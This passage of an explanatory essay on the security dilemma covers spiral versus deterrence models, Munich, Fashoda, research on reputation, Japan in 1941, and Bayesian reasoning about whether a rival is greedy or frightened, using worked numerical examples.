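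These counts also can't show that arming caused the wars. States arm against the neighbours they expect to fight, so a quarrel over territory could cause both the arms race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) raised this objection to Sample's article in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* and asked for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Every study in the table also begins with disputes, so if arming deterred some rivals from starting one, those successes would be missing. The counts do contradict the old maxim that a state which wants peace should prepare for war, at least once a dispute has begun. As svmiller points out, even Wallace's critics never found that arms races made war less likely.

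### Experiments on American and Chinese citizens

Surveys can test the psychological steps more directly. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel experiments on the American and Chinese publics. They found that, as security dilemma theory predicts, people in both countries saw their own side's actions as defensive and missed how the other side would see them. According to an abstract on Kertzer's website, the pattern was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

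The experiments also tested the usual remedy, asking people to look at the situation from the other side. This changed respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. According to the summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page, taking the other side's perspective can backfire when people feel a threat to their identity or goals. For example, someone who imagines being a Chinese admiral may realise that the admiral is frightened, or may instead realise how many ships the admiral would want. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of research on culture and judgement for American policymakers, also warns that taking the other side's perspective carries risks. Following Van Evera's advice to study how others see the world may therefore require more care than it seems to.

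Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies in surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A few sentences in a questionnaire are a weak treatment, though, and a treaty or a withdrawal of troops might do more.

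Being powerful does not seem to make people feel safer either. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in both countries in which participants imagined leading a state whose neighbour was seeking nuclear weapons. Those assigned a powerful state saw the neighbour as more threatening than those assigned a weaker one did. If leaders react the same way, those who arm their state to feel safe could end up more afraid.

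Political elites, not ordinary citizens, run foreign policy, and they decide in groups. In 1968 Jervis complained that spiral theorists applied findings about individuals to governments too freely. Kertzer's later work weakens this objection somewhat. He compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had exaggerated how much the two differ. In three further experiments, he and his colleagues found groups just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. These findings give us less reason to expect advisers to correct a leader's misreading, though none of the studies observed a cabinet in a real crisis.

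### Can states spiral without making mistakes?

Jervis explained the spiral mainly through biased judgement. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd asked whether rational states could fall into one too. In his model, each state is either greedy or security-seeking, and the private intelligence it gathers about the other leaves it either trusting or fearful. Neither state knows what the other wants or how frightened it is. Each chooses whether to build arms and whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security-seekers would have no reason to fight.

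In one outcome of the model, trusting security-seekers hold back, while fearful security-seekers and greedy states build. Building is therefore evidence that a state is greedy, but fear could also explain it. As an invented example, suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is greedy, and that half of all security-seekers are frightened enough to build. Out of 100 possible Bs, 30 would build from greed and 35 from fear. When A sees B build, it should raise its estimate that B is greedy from 30% to 30 in 65, or about 46%. A has reasoned correctly, but if B is one of the frightened ones, A has become more suspicious of a peaceful neighbour. B can reason the same way about A.

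Now suppose A is sure that its own peaceful aims are obvious. It will think a security-seeking state has no reason to build against it, so when B builds, A's estimate of the chance that B is aggressive jumps from 30% to 100%. Kydd's result means that even unbiased leaders can make each other more afraid. But bias can make that fear much greater, and it removes the doubt that might have led A to look for another explanation.

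Rational suspicion can also fall. If A holds back in this outcome, B learns that A is a trusting security-seeker, because no other type of state would hold back. Kydd found other conditions under which even frightened security-seekers hold back to show that they are harmless. Weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms racing and war, are especially likely to do this.

In "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing", also published in 1997, Kydd went further and argued that security-seekers can usually recognise one another. Besides counting a government's tanks, others can judge its aims by its ideology, its treatment of its own minorities and weaker neighbours, and whether it accepts arms control. Democracies are especially easy to judge because they argue about foreign policy in public. A state that wants only security has good reason to let others see this evidence, and if necessary it can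 also send signals that an aggressor would be unwilling to send. Kydd concluded that when mistrust does lead to war, a real aggressor is usually involved.

The two articles are compatible. The first shows that a spiral between rational security-seekers is possible, and the second argues that it should be rare because such states can learn about each other in so many ways. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors counts against the second article, since a neighbour may be certain that a government is peaceful and still arm against the next one. Testing Kydd's claim is a harder problem. Anyone who looks for greed after a war will generally find some, so the test needs evidence of each state's aims that doesn't depend on its having fought. But Jervis thinks a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even after the event, with all the records open.

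## How concessions can invite aggression

A government worried about spirals may give in to a rival's demands. If the rival is greedy, the concession can lead to the war the government hoped to avoid. This requires two mistakes, because the government must misjudge the effect of its concession and the rival must wrongly disbelieve the warnings it receives when it demands more. A spiral requires only one mistake, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out. Wars that begin with a concession aren't necessarily rarer, though, because the concession makes the later warnings hard to believe.

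### When a demand is worth making

Suppose a challenger gains 10 if the defender yields to a demand, loses 30 if the defender fights, and gets nothing if it makes no demand. If *r* is the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender will fight, the expected value of the demand is 10(1 − *r*) − 30*r*, or 10 − 40*r*. The challenger should therefore make the demand only when *r* is below 0.25. At an estimate of 0.4, the expected value is −6, and the challenger makes no demand. If a concession on some other matter lowers the estimate to 0.2, the expected value rises to 2, and the challenger makes the demand.

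How far a concession lowers the estimate depends on which other governments would have made it. Suppose 40 of 100 governments are firm enough to fight over the large demand, and the challenger begins with a small one. All 60 of the weaker governments concede it, and so do 15 of the firm ones, which think it isn't worth a quarrel. Only 15 of the 75 that conceded are firm, so the challenger's estimate falls from 40% to 20%. But if the small claim were so fair that all 40 firm governments would have granted it too, the estimate would stay at 40%. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes accordingly treat concessions to illegitimate claims as more dangerous. They add that a strong rival is more likely than a weak one to think its threats won the concession.

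The government that conceded might then warn that it will fight over the large demand. Warnings are easy to issue, so perhaps all firm governments and 80% of the others would issue one. The estimated chance that the government is firm would rise only from 20% to about 24%, and the challenger would press on. If the government also called up its reserves, which only half of the weaker governments would dare to do, the estimate would rise to a third and the challenger would stop. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis reached a similar view from psychology. People change their image of others slowly, so a state with a reputation for low resolve may have to run an obviously high risk, or fight a damaging conflict, to change that reputation. He called this plausible but untested.

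A concession can also invite aggression without changing anyone's opinion of the conceder's resolve. Suppose the territory it hands over cuts the challenger's loss from fighting from 30 to 15. The highest chance of resistance at which the challenger will still make a demand then rises from 25% to 40%. A challenger that puts the chance of resistance at 35% would have held back before the concession but will now make the demand.

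### Munich and the war of 1939

On the surface, the events that led to war in 1939 fit the deterrence model step by step. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and obtained the Sudetenland at Munich that September. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, and Britain responded by guaranteeing Poland's independence. He attacked Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

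Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, explains why Hitler's demands worked so well. Hitler kept each one specific and limited, so that the other side had little reason to fight, and backed it with a threat of force. He also said the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe. States are more willing to concede when they expect no further demands, so a greedy state has good reason to promise that it will make none. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* uses the Sudetenland crisis to examine such false assurances.

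It is harder to establish whether Hitler concluded from Munich that Britain was weak. In one record of his speech to his commanders on 22 August 1939, he calls his enemies "little worms" and says he saw them at Munich. Several conflicting versions of the speech exist. According to Consider the Source NY's *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech* (1947), the Nuremberg tribunal thought the version from the American journalist Louis Lochner too unreliable to use as evidence. But a similar remark appears in other versions.

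In the same speech Hitler also gave military reasons for confidence. He said that a blockade would fail because Germany could get supplies from the east, and that the French could not attack successfully from behind the Maginot Line. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, thinks reasons of this kind mattered most. He examined the crises of the 1930s and found that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance rather than by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

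Even if Press is right, the concession at Munich may have encouraged Hitler because it shifted the military balance. Czechoslovakia's main border fortifications were in the Sudetenland, and losing them left the rest of the country almost defenceless. Germany occupied it six months later and acquired Czech tanks and the Škoda arms works.

Churchill claimed that Britain, France and the Soviet Union together could "easily" have stopped Hitler in 1938, as Peden recounts in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis agrees that Britain and France would have done better to fight early, but doubts that they could have avoided fighting, because Hitler preferred war to giving up his aims and the Allies would eventually have preferred war to granting them. Jervis notes that Hitler could have been deterred in almost no account except A. J. P. Taylor's, which portrays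 him as an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by acquiescing. If most historians are right about Hitler, the concessions strengthened him without satisfying him, but his misjudgement of British resolve did not cause the war.

It isn't clear what Hitler misjudged. Jervis wrote in 1988 that Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 whether Britain would fight. His earlier *Deterrence and Perception* says that Hitler expected Britain and France to fight that September, but to make peace once Poland had fallen. If so, deterring him required convincing him that Britain would keep fighting after losing the first battles, not just that it would declare war. Churchill seems to have understood this. In 1938 he told a German diplomat that a war, once begun, would go on "to the bitter end".

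### Fashoda, 1898

Firmness worked at Fashoda, a small post on the White Nile in what is now South Sudan. In July 1898, after a two-year march across Africa, Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand arrived with well under 200 men and claimed the post for France. Britain regarded the Nile as vital to its control of Egypt. In September General Kitchener, who had just destroyed the Sudanese army at Omdurman, arrived with gunboats and a much larger force. The British government refused to discuss French claims until Marchand left, and it prepared the fleet for war. In early November the French government ordered him to withdraw.

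In 1895 Sir Edward Grey, then a junior minister, had told Parliament that Britain would view a French expedition to the upper Nile as an unfriendly act, but France sent Marchand anyway. The gunboats and the fleet worked better than this warning, partly because France was in a poor position to resist. Its navy was weaker, its Russian ally offered little help, the Dreyfus affair was dividing the country, and its foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, knew that Germany was the greater danger. The Nile also mattered much more to Britain than to France. Because Britain had these advantages, its success is weak evidence of how firmness would work against a stronger rival that cared more about the dispute.

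The French retreat shows that yielding does not always invite further demands. Britain, whose demand was limited, got the Nile valley and did not go on to threaten France elsewhere. In 1904 the two countries settled their colonial quarrels.

### Does backing down damage credibility?

Thomas Schelling and other deterrence theorists thought a retreat in one place would encourage challenges elsewhere, and American presidents often agreed. Harry Truman defended intervention in Korea by arguing that failing to respond would invite aggression in other places. In the early 1980s Jervis complained that scholars knew very little about whether this was true. They could not say how long a reputation for resolve lasted, or whether it belonged to a leader, a regime or a country.

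In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer examined whether backing down damages a state's reputation for resolve, using three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. He started from the psychological idea that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversaries are pleased and decide that it had no choice, so they don't expect it to back down next time. When it stands firm, they decide that it is stubborn. Mercer concluded from these cases that states can gain a reputation for resolve among their adversaries but rarely lose one by retreating.

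Press's 2005 book, *Calculating Credibility*, extended his research to American and British judgements of the Soviet Union during the Berlin crises of 1958–61, and to American judgements during the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials continued to take his threats seriously as Soviet power grew. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* quotes Press's observation that the same leaders who ignored an enemy's record assumed the enemy was studying theirs.

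Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that Press looked for the effects of past behaviour too late, after a crisis had begun. By then, leaders concentrate on fresh information such as troop movements, and the rival's past behaviour has already shaped their view of its interests. An official who says a rival has little interest in some territory may think so because the rival gave way over similar territory before.

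The Falklands war of 1982 shows how concessions could invite aggression. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, concluded from Britain's conduct since Suez in 1956, and especially its failure to use force in Rhodesia, that it would not fight for the islands. This reasoning came up in discussions before the invasion, so someone who read only the records of the crisis that followed would miss it.

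Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the effect more widely using a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and gave the event less weight each year until it dropped out after a decade. They then measured how often other countries started disputes with it, allowing for factors such as relative power, distance, alliances and how many disputes it had been in. The table compares countries that had backed down in the previous year with those that had not backed down for ten years.

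| Type of retreat and later challenge | Difference in the chance of a challenge |
|---|---|
| Any retreat, challenge from any country | More than twice as likely |
| Any retreat, leaving out the country that won the concession | About 60% more likely |
| Retreat over territory, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| Retreat over something else, new challenge over territory | Somewhat more likely, but possibly by chance |

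A change of leader made no clear difference, which partly answers one of Jervis's questions. Winning a conflict also seemed to deter challenges. Countries without a recent victory were 50% more likely to face a challenge than those that had won the year before. But a victory may show military strength as much as resolve.

These results count against Mercer's claim that retreats don't harm a state's reputation. They don't prove that reputation was the cause, since a country in political turmoil may be both more likely to yield and more tempting to attack. The effect remained when the same pairs of countries were compared over time, but that comparison would not rule out temporary turmoil as the explanation. The results also give little support to the idea that a state must fight over minor places to protect major ones. Ted Hopf had found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about American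 behaviour in Europe or East Asia from American conduct in peripheral regions. A critic in War on the Rocks accepted that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States therefore has to intervene in one country to coerce another.

Since then, according to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars have increasingly agreed that reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders. They now disagree more about how much a reputation formed in one dispute affects others. The evidence for an effect is strongest when the same kind of dispute recurs.

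### When giving way is rational

If backing down attracts challengers, a state might have reason to resist every demand. Economists describe a similar policy using a chain store that cuts its prices whenever a small competitor opens nearby. The store loses money each time but hopes to discourage other competitors from opening. Jervis points out that this works only if they expect the store to cut its prices again.

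Daniel Treisman's article "Rational Appeasement" (2004) questions whether a state with several challengers should resist them all. Fighting one uses up money and troops that it needs against the rest. A draining victory over a minor issue may therefore encourage the remaining challengers, who will see that the state is more willing to fight than they thought but less able to. Britain's dealings with the United States around 1900 fit this argument. Britain gave way over a canal in Central America and the Alaskan border, which freed ships and attention for threats nearer home, and the Americans did not go on to demand Canada.

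British leaders in the 1930s faced a worse version of the same problem. In late 1937 their military chiefs warned that they could not see how Britain could fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Peden notes that Churchill, in his later account, wrote comparatively little about Italy and Japan. Historians who used the British archives, which opened in the late 1960s, paid much more attention to Britain's economic and military limits, but *New Perspectives on Appeasement* says that writers on international relations had scarcely noticed this. These limits were a good reason to conciliate at least one of the three countries, but they don't show that Germany was the right choice, since it was the strongest and the least likely to stop.

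Robert Powell (1996) considered a state that is losing ground to a rival and doesn't know how much the rival wants. He found that it can be rational to concede in steps, learn from the rival's response, and fight only when the demands become too large. The state may know from the start that this approach could fail.

Whether a defender should concede depends on how likely it is that the rival's aims are limited and how much worse a later war would be. In a simplified example, suppose the defender loses 10 by conceding and would lose 40 by fighting now. If the rival's aims are limited, the concession ends the matter. If they are not, war comes later anyway and the defender loses another 60, because it will be weaker by then. Conceding has the lower expected loss only if the chance that the rival's aims are limited is above one half. If the defender can rearm in the meantime and keep the loss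 from a later war at 40, a chance above one quarter is enough. Chamberlain's supporters say that Munich gave Britain time to build fighters and radar stations, but his critics reply that Germany used the time to arm as well.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings show that such concessions carry a risk, but making them can still be reasonable. Any one country is unlikely to start a dispute with another in a given year, so a government may accept double that small risk to avoid a war it would otherwise have to fight now.

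### Challengers driven by need

In the deterrence model, the challenger is an opportunist that attacks when it expects the defender to yield. Lebow and Stein objected that many challengers act from need, as the Argentine junta and Egypt's leaders did. A leader who expects to lose power or territory by doing nothing will take risks that an opportunist would refuse.

In the earlier example, doing nothing was worth 0. If it is instead worth -20 to the challenger, because the government will probably fall, the challenger does better by making its demand whenever *r* is below 0.75. A 60% chance of resistance would not stop this challenger, though it is far more than enough to stop an opportunist. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 looks like such a gamble. As Jervis recounts, the army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and the navy expected to lose half its ships, but Japan's leaders thought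 their military position would only get worse.

Levy adds a psychological reason why such states are hard to deter. People take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and a state that has lost territory usually still thinks of it as its own. Egyptian leaders could therefore see an Israeli threat over Sinai as a further loss rather than as the consequence of a risky attempt at gain.

Deterrence theorists can account for all of this by changing the challenger's payoffs in their models. Lebow and Stein's more damaging claim was that need also distorts how leaders read the evidence. If so, a clearer warning may do little good, and a harsher one may add to the fear behind the challenge. They therefore wanted governments to base their policy on whether need or opportunity was driving the challenger, and to offer more reassurance when it was need.

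Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal replied in 1989 that critics of deterrence had drawn their conclusions mainly from its failures. Suppose 100 states consider an attack, 90 from opportunity and 10 from need, and threats stop 88 of the first group and 4 of the second. Eight states then attack, six of them from need. Someone who studied only those eight would conclude that most challengers were desperate and that deterrence didn't work, although it had stopped 92 attacks.

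Deterrence successes are hard to identify, because a state that does not attack may have been afraid to or may never have intended to. When Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a list of deterrence cases that included successes, Lebow and Stein rejected most of the cases, often because they saw no good evidence that anyone had planned an attack. Scholars have no agreed list of successes to compare with the failures.

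Need and opportunity can also operate together. Troubles at home gave the Argentine junta a reason to invade, and Britain's colonial record suggested that doing so would not lead to war. Britain also announced in 1981 that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only naval patrol ship in the area. Keeping the ship would have cost little, but the junta was so desperate that it might have invaded anyway.

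## How to tell a greedy rival from a frightened one

A rival can want more territory and also fear losing what it has. Neither of Jervis's models describes such a rival, because one assumes fear and the other assumes greed. In his 1992 article, Glaser therefore asked separately whether a rival would expand even if it were safe and whether it feels safe. The answers give four types of rival.

| | Feels secure | Feels insecure |
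|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Has no reason to expand, though threats could give it one | The rival in the spiral model, which threats frighten |
| **Greedy** | The rival in the deterrence model, which concessions encourage | Threats restrain it and also provoke it |

Glaser prefers "not greedy" to the usual "status quo" because a state that is content with its borders may still start a war to protect itself. He notes that insecure states also take a harder line in crises, are less willing to compromise, and have more reason to attack before their position gets worse. A government may therefore have to deter a rival that wants only safety. By the same reasoning, evidence that German leaders wanted war in 1914 refutes the spiral model only if it also shows that they wanted it for some reason other than fear.

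Greed and fear are both matters of degree, and Glaser admits that a single measure of insecurity could hide important differences. A state facing a small threat to its capital might be as insecure overall as one facing a large threat to distant colonies, but need to be treated quite differently.

Greed and fear can also be hard to tell apart because they sometimes have the same source. A government that judges evidence badly may justify its conquests as self-defence and come to believe it. When its neighbours ally against it, it may not realise that they are reacting to its conquests, and may conclude that it was in danger all along.

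### Japan in 1941

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale war against China in 1937. In a paper on Japanese-American relations between the wars, Clark argues that Japan changed from a security-seeking state into a greedy one in 1931. But its leaders also had security reasons for expanding. Japan imported most of its oil, chiefly from the United States, and officers who had studied Germany's defeat in 1918 believed that a country dependent on imports could not survive a long war. An empire with its own raw materials could have made Japan both richer and safer.

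In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, which brought them closer to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped. American officials wanted to restrain Japan, but the Japanese navy had fuel for two years at most, and its leaders argued that any war should come soon. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

The challenger from the previous section shows why neither simple model helps with a state like this. Making its demand was worth 10 − 40*r*, where *r* was the chance that the defender would fight, and doing nothing was worth 0. With *r* at 20%, the demand was worth 2, so the challenger made it.

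Now suppose the defender imposes an embargo and builds up its forces, which raises the estimate of *r* to 50%. The demand is now worth −10, so a secure greedy state would stop. But for an insecure greedy state, the embargo has also cut the value of doing nothing to −20, so it attacks. If the defender lifts the embargo and reverses the buildup, doing nothing is worth 0 again, but *r* falls back to 20% and the demand is worth making again.

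In this example, the defender can prevent the attack only by both keeping *r* at 50% and leaving the challenger tolerably safe if it does not attack. For the United States in 1941, that might have meant a firm commitment to defend Southeast Asia, together with continued oil sales. But Japan was using the oil to fight in China, so selling it would have helped the Japanese army continue a war that the United States wanted to end.

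Scholars still disagree about how much fear and greed each contributed. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) gives two reasons why a weaker state might start a war for economic ends. It may fear that its position will deteriorate further, or, as Van Evera argued about Germany and Japan, it may see a chance to conquer land rich in resources because attacking is easier than defending. Japan's leaders could have had both reasons. Glaser points out that a government facing an insecure greedy rival may adopt the same policy as one that can't tell whether its rival is frightened or greedy.

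### Who governs, and how well they judge

Jervis mostly asked how a rival's leaders would change their minds. Glaser adds that a defender's policy can change who those leaders are. In August 1941 Japan's prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, proposed a meeting with Roosevelt, but Washington wanted agreement on the main issues first. Konoe resigned in October after the army refused to withdraw from China, and the war minister, Hideki Tojo, replaced him. Japan's government was then more willing to fight, though perhaps none of its members had learned anything new about the United States. Konoe, who had also been prime minister when the war in China began to spread in 1937, might not have been able to deliver an agreement anyway.

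Glaser expects a defender's threats and arming to help hard-liners in the rival's government, who can cite them as proof of danger. Moderates can reply that their own country's earlier build-up provoked the threats, but he doubts they can keep winning that argument unless the defender soon answers their country's restraint with some of its own. A government's correct diagnosis of a rival can therefore become wrong within months, and its own actions may be part of the reason.

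Governments can also misjudge threats because of how their institutions work. Jervis had traced errors to the minds of individual leaders. Glaser, drawing on work by Van Evera and Jack Snyder, adds what he calls national-level failures of evaluation. An army may exaggerate the advantage of attacking because offensive plans bring it money and independence, and civilians may lack the expertise to challenge it. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Snyder found that strategists in expanding states such as Japan often claimed that an empire must grow or die. He traced such claims largely to domestic coalitions whose members traded support for one another's expansionist projects.

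Japan had people who could judge the evidence. In August 1941 young officials at its Total War Research Institute simulated a war with the United States and told ministers that Japan would lose. Tojo replied that wars don't go according to plan, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904. Scholars disagree about how common such failures are. Some have found the analysis behind Tirpitz's fleet faulty, but Scott Sagan argued that Germany had sound strategic reasons for many of its policies before 1914.

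American governments have had the same trouble. Around 1970 the United States began fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. Glaser cites the historian Raymond Garthoff's finding that supporters of these weapons exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology. He adds that Moscow saw the American missiles as a growing threat. A Soviet analyst might reasonably have taken the programme as evidence of American greed, though it partly reflected a poor assessment of what the Soviets were doing.

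### What a clue is worth

A government can misjudge a rival in two ways, and *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) gives examples of both. It may fail to warn a rival that is about to attack, as Schaub thinks the United States did before the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. Or it may try to deter an attack that nobody is planning. Schaub counts Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba as the second kind of mistake, because Khrushchev wrongly believed that an American attempt to overthrow Castro was imminent.

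Evidence helps to avoid these errors only if greedy and security-seeking states would produce it at different rates. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference a clue should make. Let *G* mean that the rival is greedy, *S* that it is security-seeking, and *E* the evidence. Then:

*P(G|E) = P(E|G)P(G) / [P(E|G)P(G) + P(E|S)P(S)]*

The left side is the probability that the rival is greedy, given the evidence. *P(G)* is that probability before the evidence, and *P(E|G)* is how often a greedy state would produce such evidence.

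Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking, and it holds back from deploying a new missile to see whether the rival will do the same. Suppose also that security-seeking states would reciprocate 80% of the time and greedy ones 30% of the time. Out of 200 possible rivals, 100 of each type, 80 security-seekers and 30 greedy states would reciprocate, so a rival that reciprocates has a 30 in 110 chance of being greedy, or about 0.27. The other 20 security-seekers and 70 greedy states would refuse, so a rival that refuses has a 70 in 90 chance of being greedy, or about 0.78.

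Now suppose the government looks at whether the rival is arming, and both types would arm 90% of the time. Of the 180 rivals that arm, 90 are greedy, so the probability that the rival is greedy stays at 0.5. The new tanks may be frightening and may require a military response, but the government learns nothing from them about the rival's motives. The political scientist James Fearon notes that what arming reveals about a state is one of the central issues in both the spiral and deterrence models.

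These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate how a clue can be useful while falling well short of proof. After the rival reciprocates, the government's trust in it rises from 50% to 73%. The vulnerable country in the stag hunt needed just over 71% trust before cooperating was worthwhile, so this one response would be enough to change its policy, provided it could also count on a peaceful rival to cooperate.

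People who start from different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who thought the rival 80% likely to be greedy should come down to 60% when it reciprocates, while someone who began at 20% should come down to about 9%. The first may still recommend deterrence while the second recommends conciliation.

### Comparing the evidence

A rival's assurances are weak evidence of its aims, but its hostile statements can be stronger evidence. In 1876 Russia asked Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, what Germany would do if Russia fought Austria-Hungary. He replied that Germany could not allow a defeat so severe that Austria-Hungary would cease to be a great power. From then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager recounts this exchange in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) and argues that a less resolved state has a reason not to bluff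 in this way, because an unfriendly answer can damage relations even if the state never acts on it. Bismarck was risking Russia's goodwill, whereas a state that promises peace takes no such risk.

Ideology is good evidence when it is specific. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that Germany should take land in the east, and few leaders who wanted only security would have published that. But most official doctrines are vaguer. Soviet leaders expected communism to triumph throughout the world, which was compatible both with planning to conquer Western Europe and with waiting for revolutions there. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato also doubts that states can trust others that share their ideology. His main example is Germany, which fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. This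 example depends on calling the kaiser's Germany liberal, which many historians would not do.

Past conduct is more informative when the rival faced no pressing danger. A frightened state and a greedy one might both occupy a mountain pass that an enemy could invade through, but the frightened one would have much less reason to annex a rich province on the far side of a weak and friendly neighbour. Rosato argues that even a clear record is a reliable guide only if the leader, the goals, and the domestic and international situations all stay the same, which they seldom do.

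Analysts may also misjudge whom an action was meant to influence. Schaub separates explanations in which a government is trying to influence other countries from those in which it is trying to win support at home. A missile test before a party congress might be a warning to a neighbour or an attempt to please the generals. Even when a rival is responding to other countries, its actions may reflect their conduct more than its own character. Schaub quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who thought that Soviet behaviour was largely a reaction to how Americans treated Soviet leaders.

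Jervis had hoped that buying defensive weapons would identify a state as security-seeking. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives through its forces only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If attack has the advantage, giving up offensive weapons leaves a state dangerously exposed. If defence has the advantage, greedy states will buy defensive weapons too, and a peaceful state can stand out only by making very large cuts. States would therefore find it hard to learn each other's motives from their forces in the situation Jervis considered safest, though they would also have less need to know them.

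Offensive weapons may not prove that a rival is greedy. Glaser notes that a state might buy weapons it doesn't need so it can trade them away in arms control talks, or because of its domestic politics.

A government can learn more from a rival's response to restraint, because the government chooses the test. How much it learns depends largely on what the rival must give up to reciprocate. If reciprocating takes little sacrifice and a greedy rival realises that the other side is testing it, it may reciprocate 70% of the time instead of 30%. If we start again from even odds and assume that security-seekers reciprocate 80% of the time, reciprocation then lowers the probability that the rival is greedy only to about 47%. Perhaps 50% of security-seekers and 10% of greedy states would pass a more demanding test, such as pulling an army back from a frontier. A rival that passes this test is only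 about 17% likely to be greedy.

But half of the security-seekers in this example fail the demanding test, and the most frightened would probably be among them. They would look greedy because of the same fear that led them to arm.

### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Some scholars think no combination of clues would be enough. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers can never be certain of each other's intentions, so the safest course is to gain as much power as possible. Scholars call this view offensive realism. Defensive realists such as Glaser reply that states can often make themselves safer by showing restraint.

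Rosato gave the pessimists' case in detail in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014). By intentions he means a state's plans for threatening or using force. According to his Belfer Center brief, only a handful of people know these plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them. An aggressor has reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter predators. Working out what a state ultimately wants may not help, since a state seeking security might plan to get it by destroying its rivals. Like Jervis, he points out that historians disagree about such aims even with open archives, citing imperial Germany and the Soviet Union.

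Rosato considers future intentions an even greater problem, since a change of leader, technology or alliances can alter them. Suppose a government is 95% sure that its neighbour is peaceful today, and a peaceful neighbour has a 5% chance each year of turning permanently greedy. After ten years, the chance that the neighbour is still peaceful is about 57%. Behaviour can also change while aims stay the same. In letters published by ChinaMed (2026) about whether China's statements show lasting intentions, one critic argued that even if Beijing's goals had not changed, its tolerance for risk had grown with its capabilities.

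Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered Rosato in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*. All four critics had written about how states can learn about one another. In Glaser's and Kydd's theories, a state only needs to revise its estimate of whether a rival is peaceful enough to change its best policy, and it can do that without being certain. Mark Haas had argued that leaders judge foreign threats partly by how far another government's ideology is from their own, and John Owen had argued that liberal states tend to trust each other.

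Much of this disagreement is about how confident a state must be before it can cooperate. In the stag hunt, that depended on how much a player stood to lose from misplaced trust. Rosato is right that governments rarely reach certainty, but many decisions don't require it. His argument is strongest for states with little margin for error.

*Against Optimism* (Rosato 2021) also disputes the claim that several weak clues can together be a reliable guide to intentions, on the grounds that every available clue is consistent with both peaceful and hostile ones. But a clue can be consistent with both and still be more likely under one. Suppose security-seeking states would produce each of five clues 60% of the time and greedy states 40% of the time. If a government starts from even odds and sees all five, the probability of greed falls to about 12% if the clues are independent. If all five come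 from a single decision to look harmless, they should count as one clue, and the probability falls only to 40%. A friendly speech, a cultural exchange and a cancelled exercise in the same week may therefore be little more informative than the speech alone.

Bayes' rule provides no similar answer to the problem of future intentions, but a state doesn't have to respond today to everything a neighbour might want in ten years. If it could tell that a hostile government was likely to take power there and rearm in time, it can risk trusting the present one. Rosato's objection is much stronger if rearming would take longer than the neighbour needs to prepare an attack.

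### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who had worked in Israeli military intelligence, studied which evidence governments actually used to judge a rival's intentions. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) covers the same three cases.

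She compared her explanation with three others, in which observers judge a rival by its military capabilities, its military doctrine or its costly signals. None of the three could explain why leaders and intelligence services in the same country reached different conclusions, or why leaders disagreed with each other. She found that intelligence services focused on the rival's weapons, which they could count and had long experience of tracking. Leaders preferred vivid information, especially their own impressions of the people they met. They also gave more weight to evidence that fitted their theories of the rival, and sometimes ignored costly signals.

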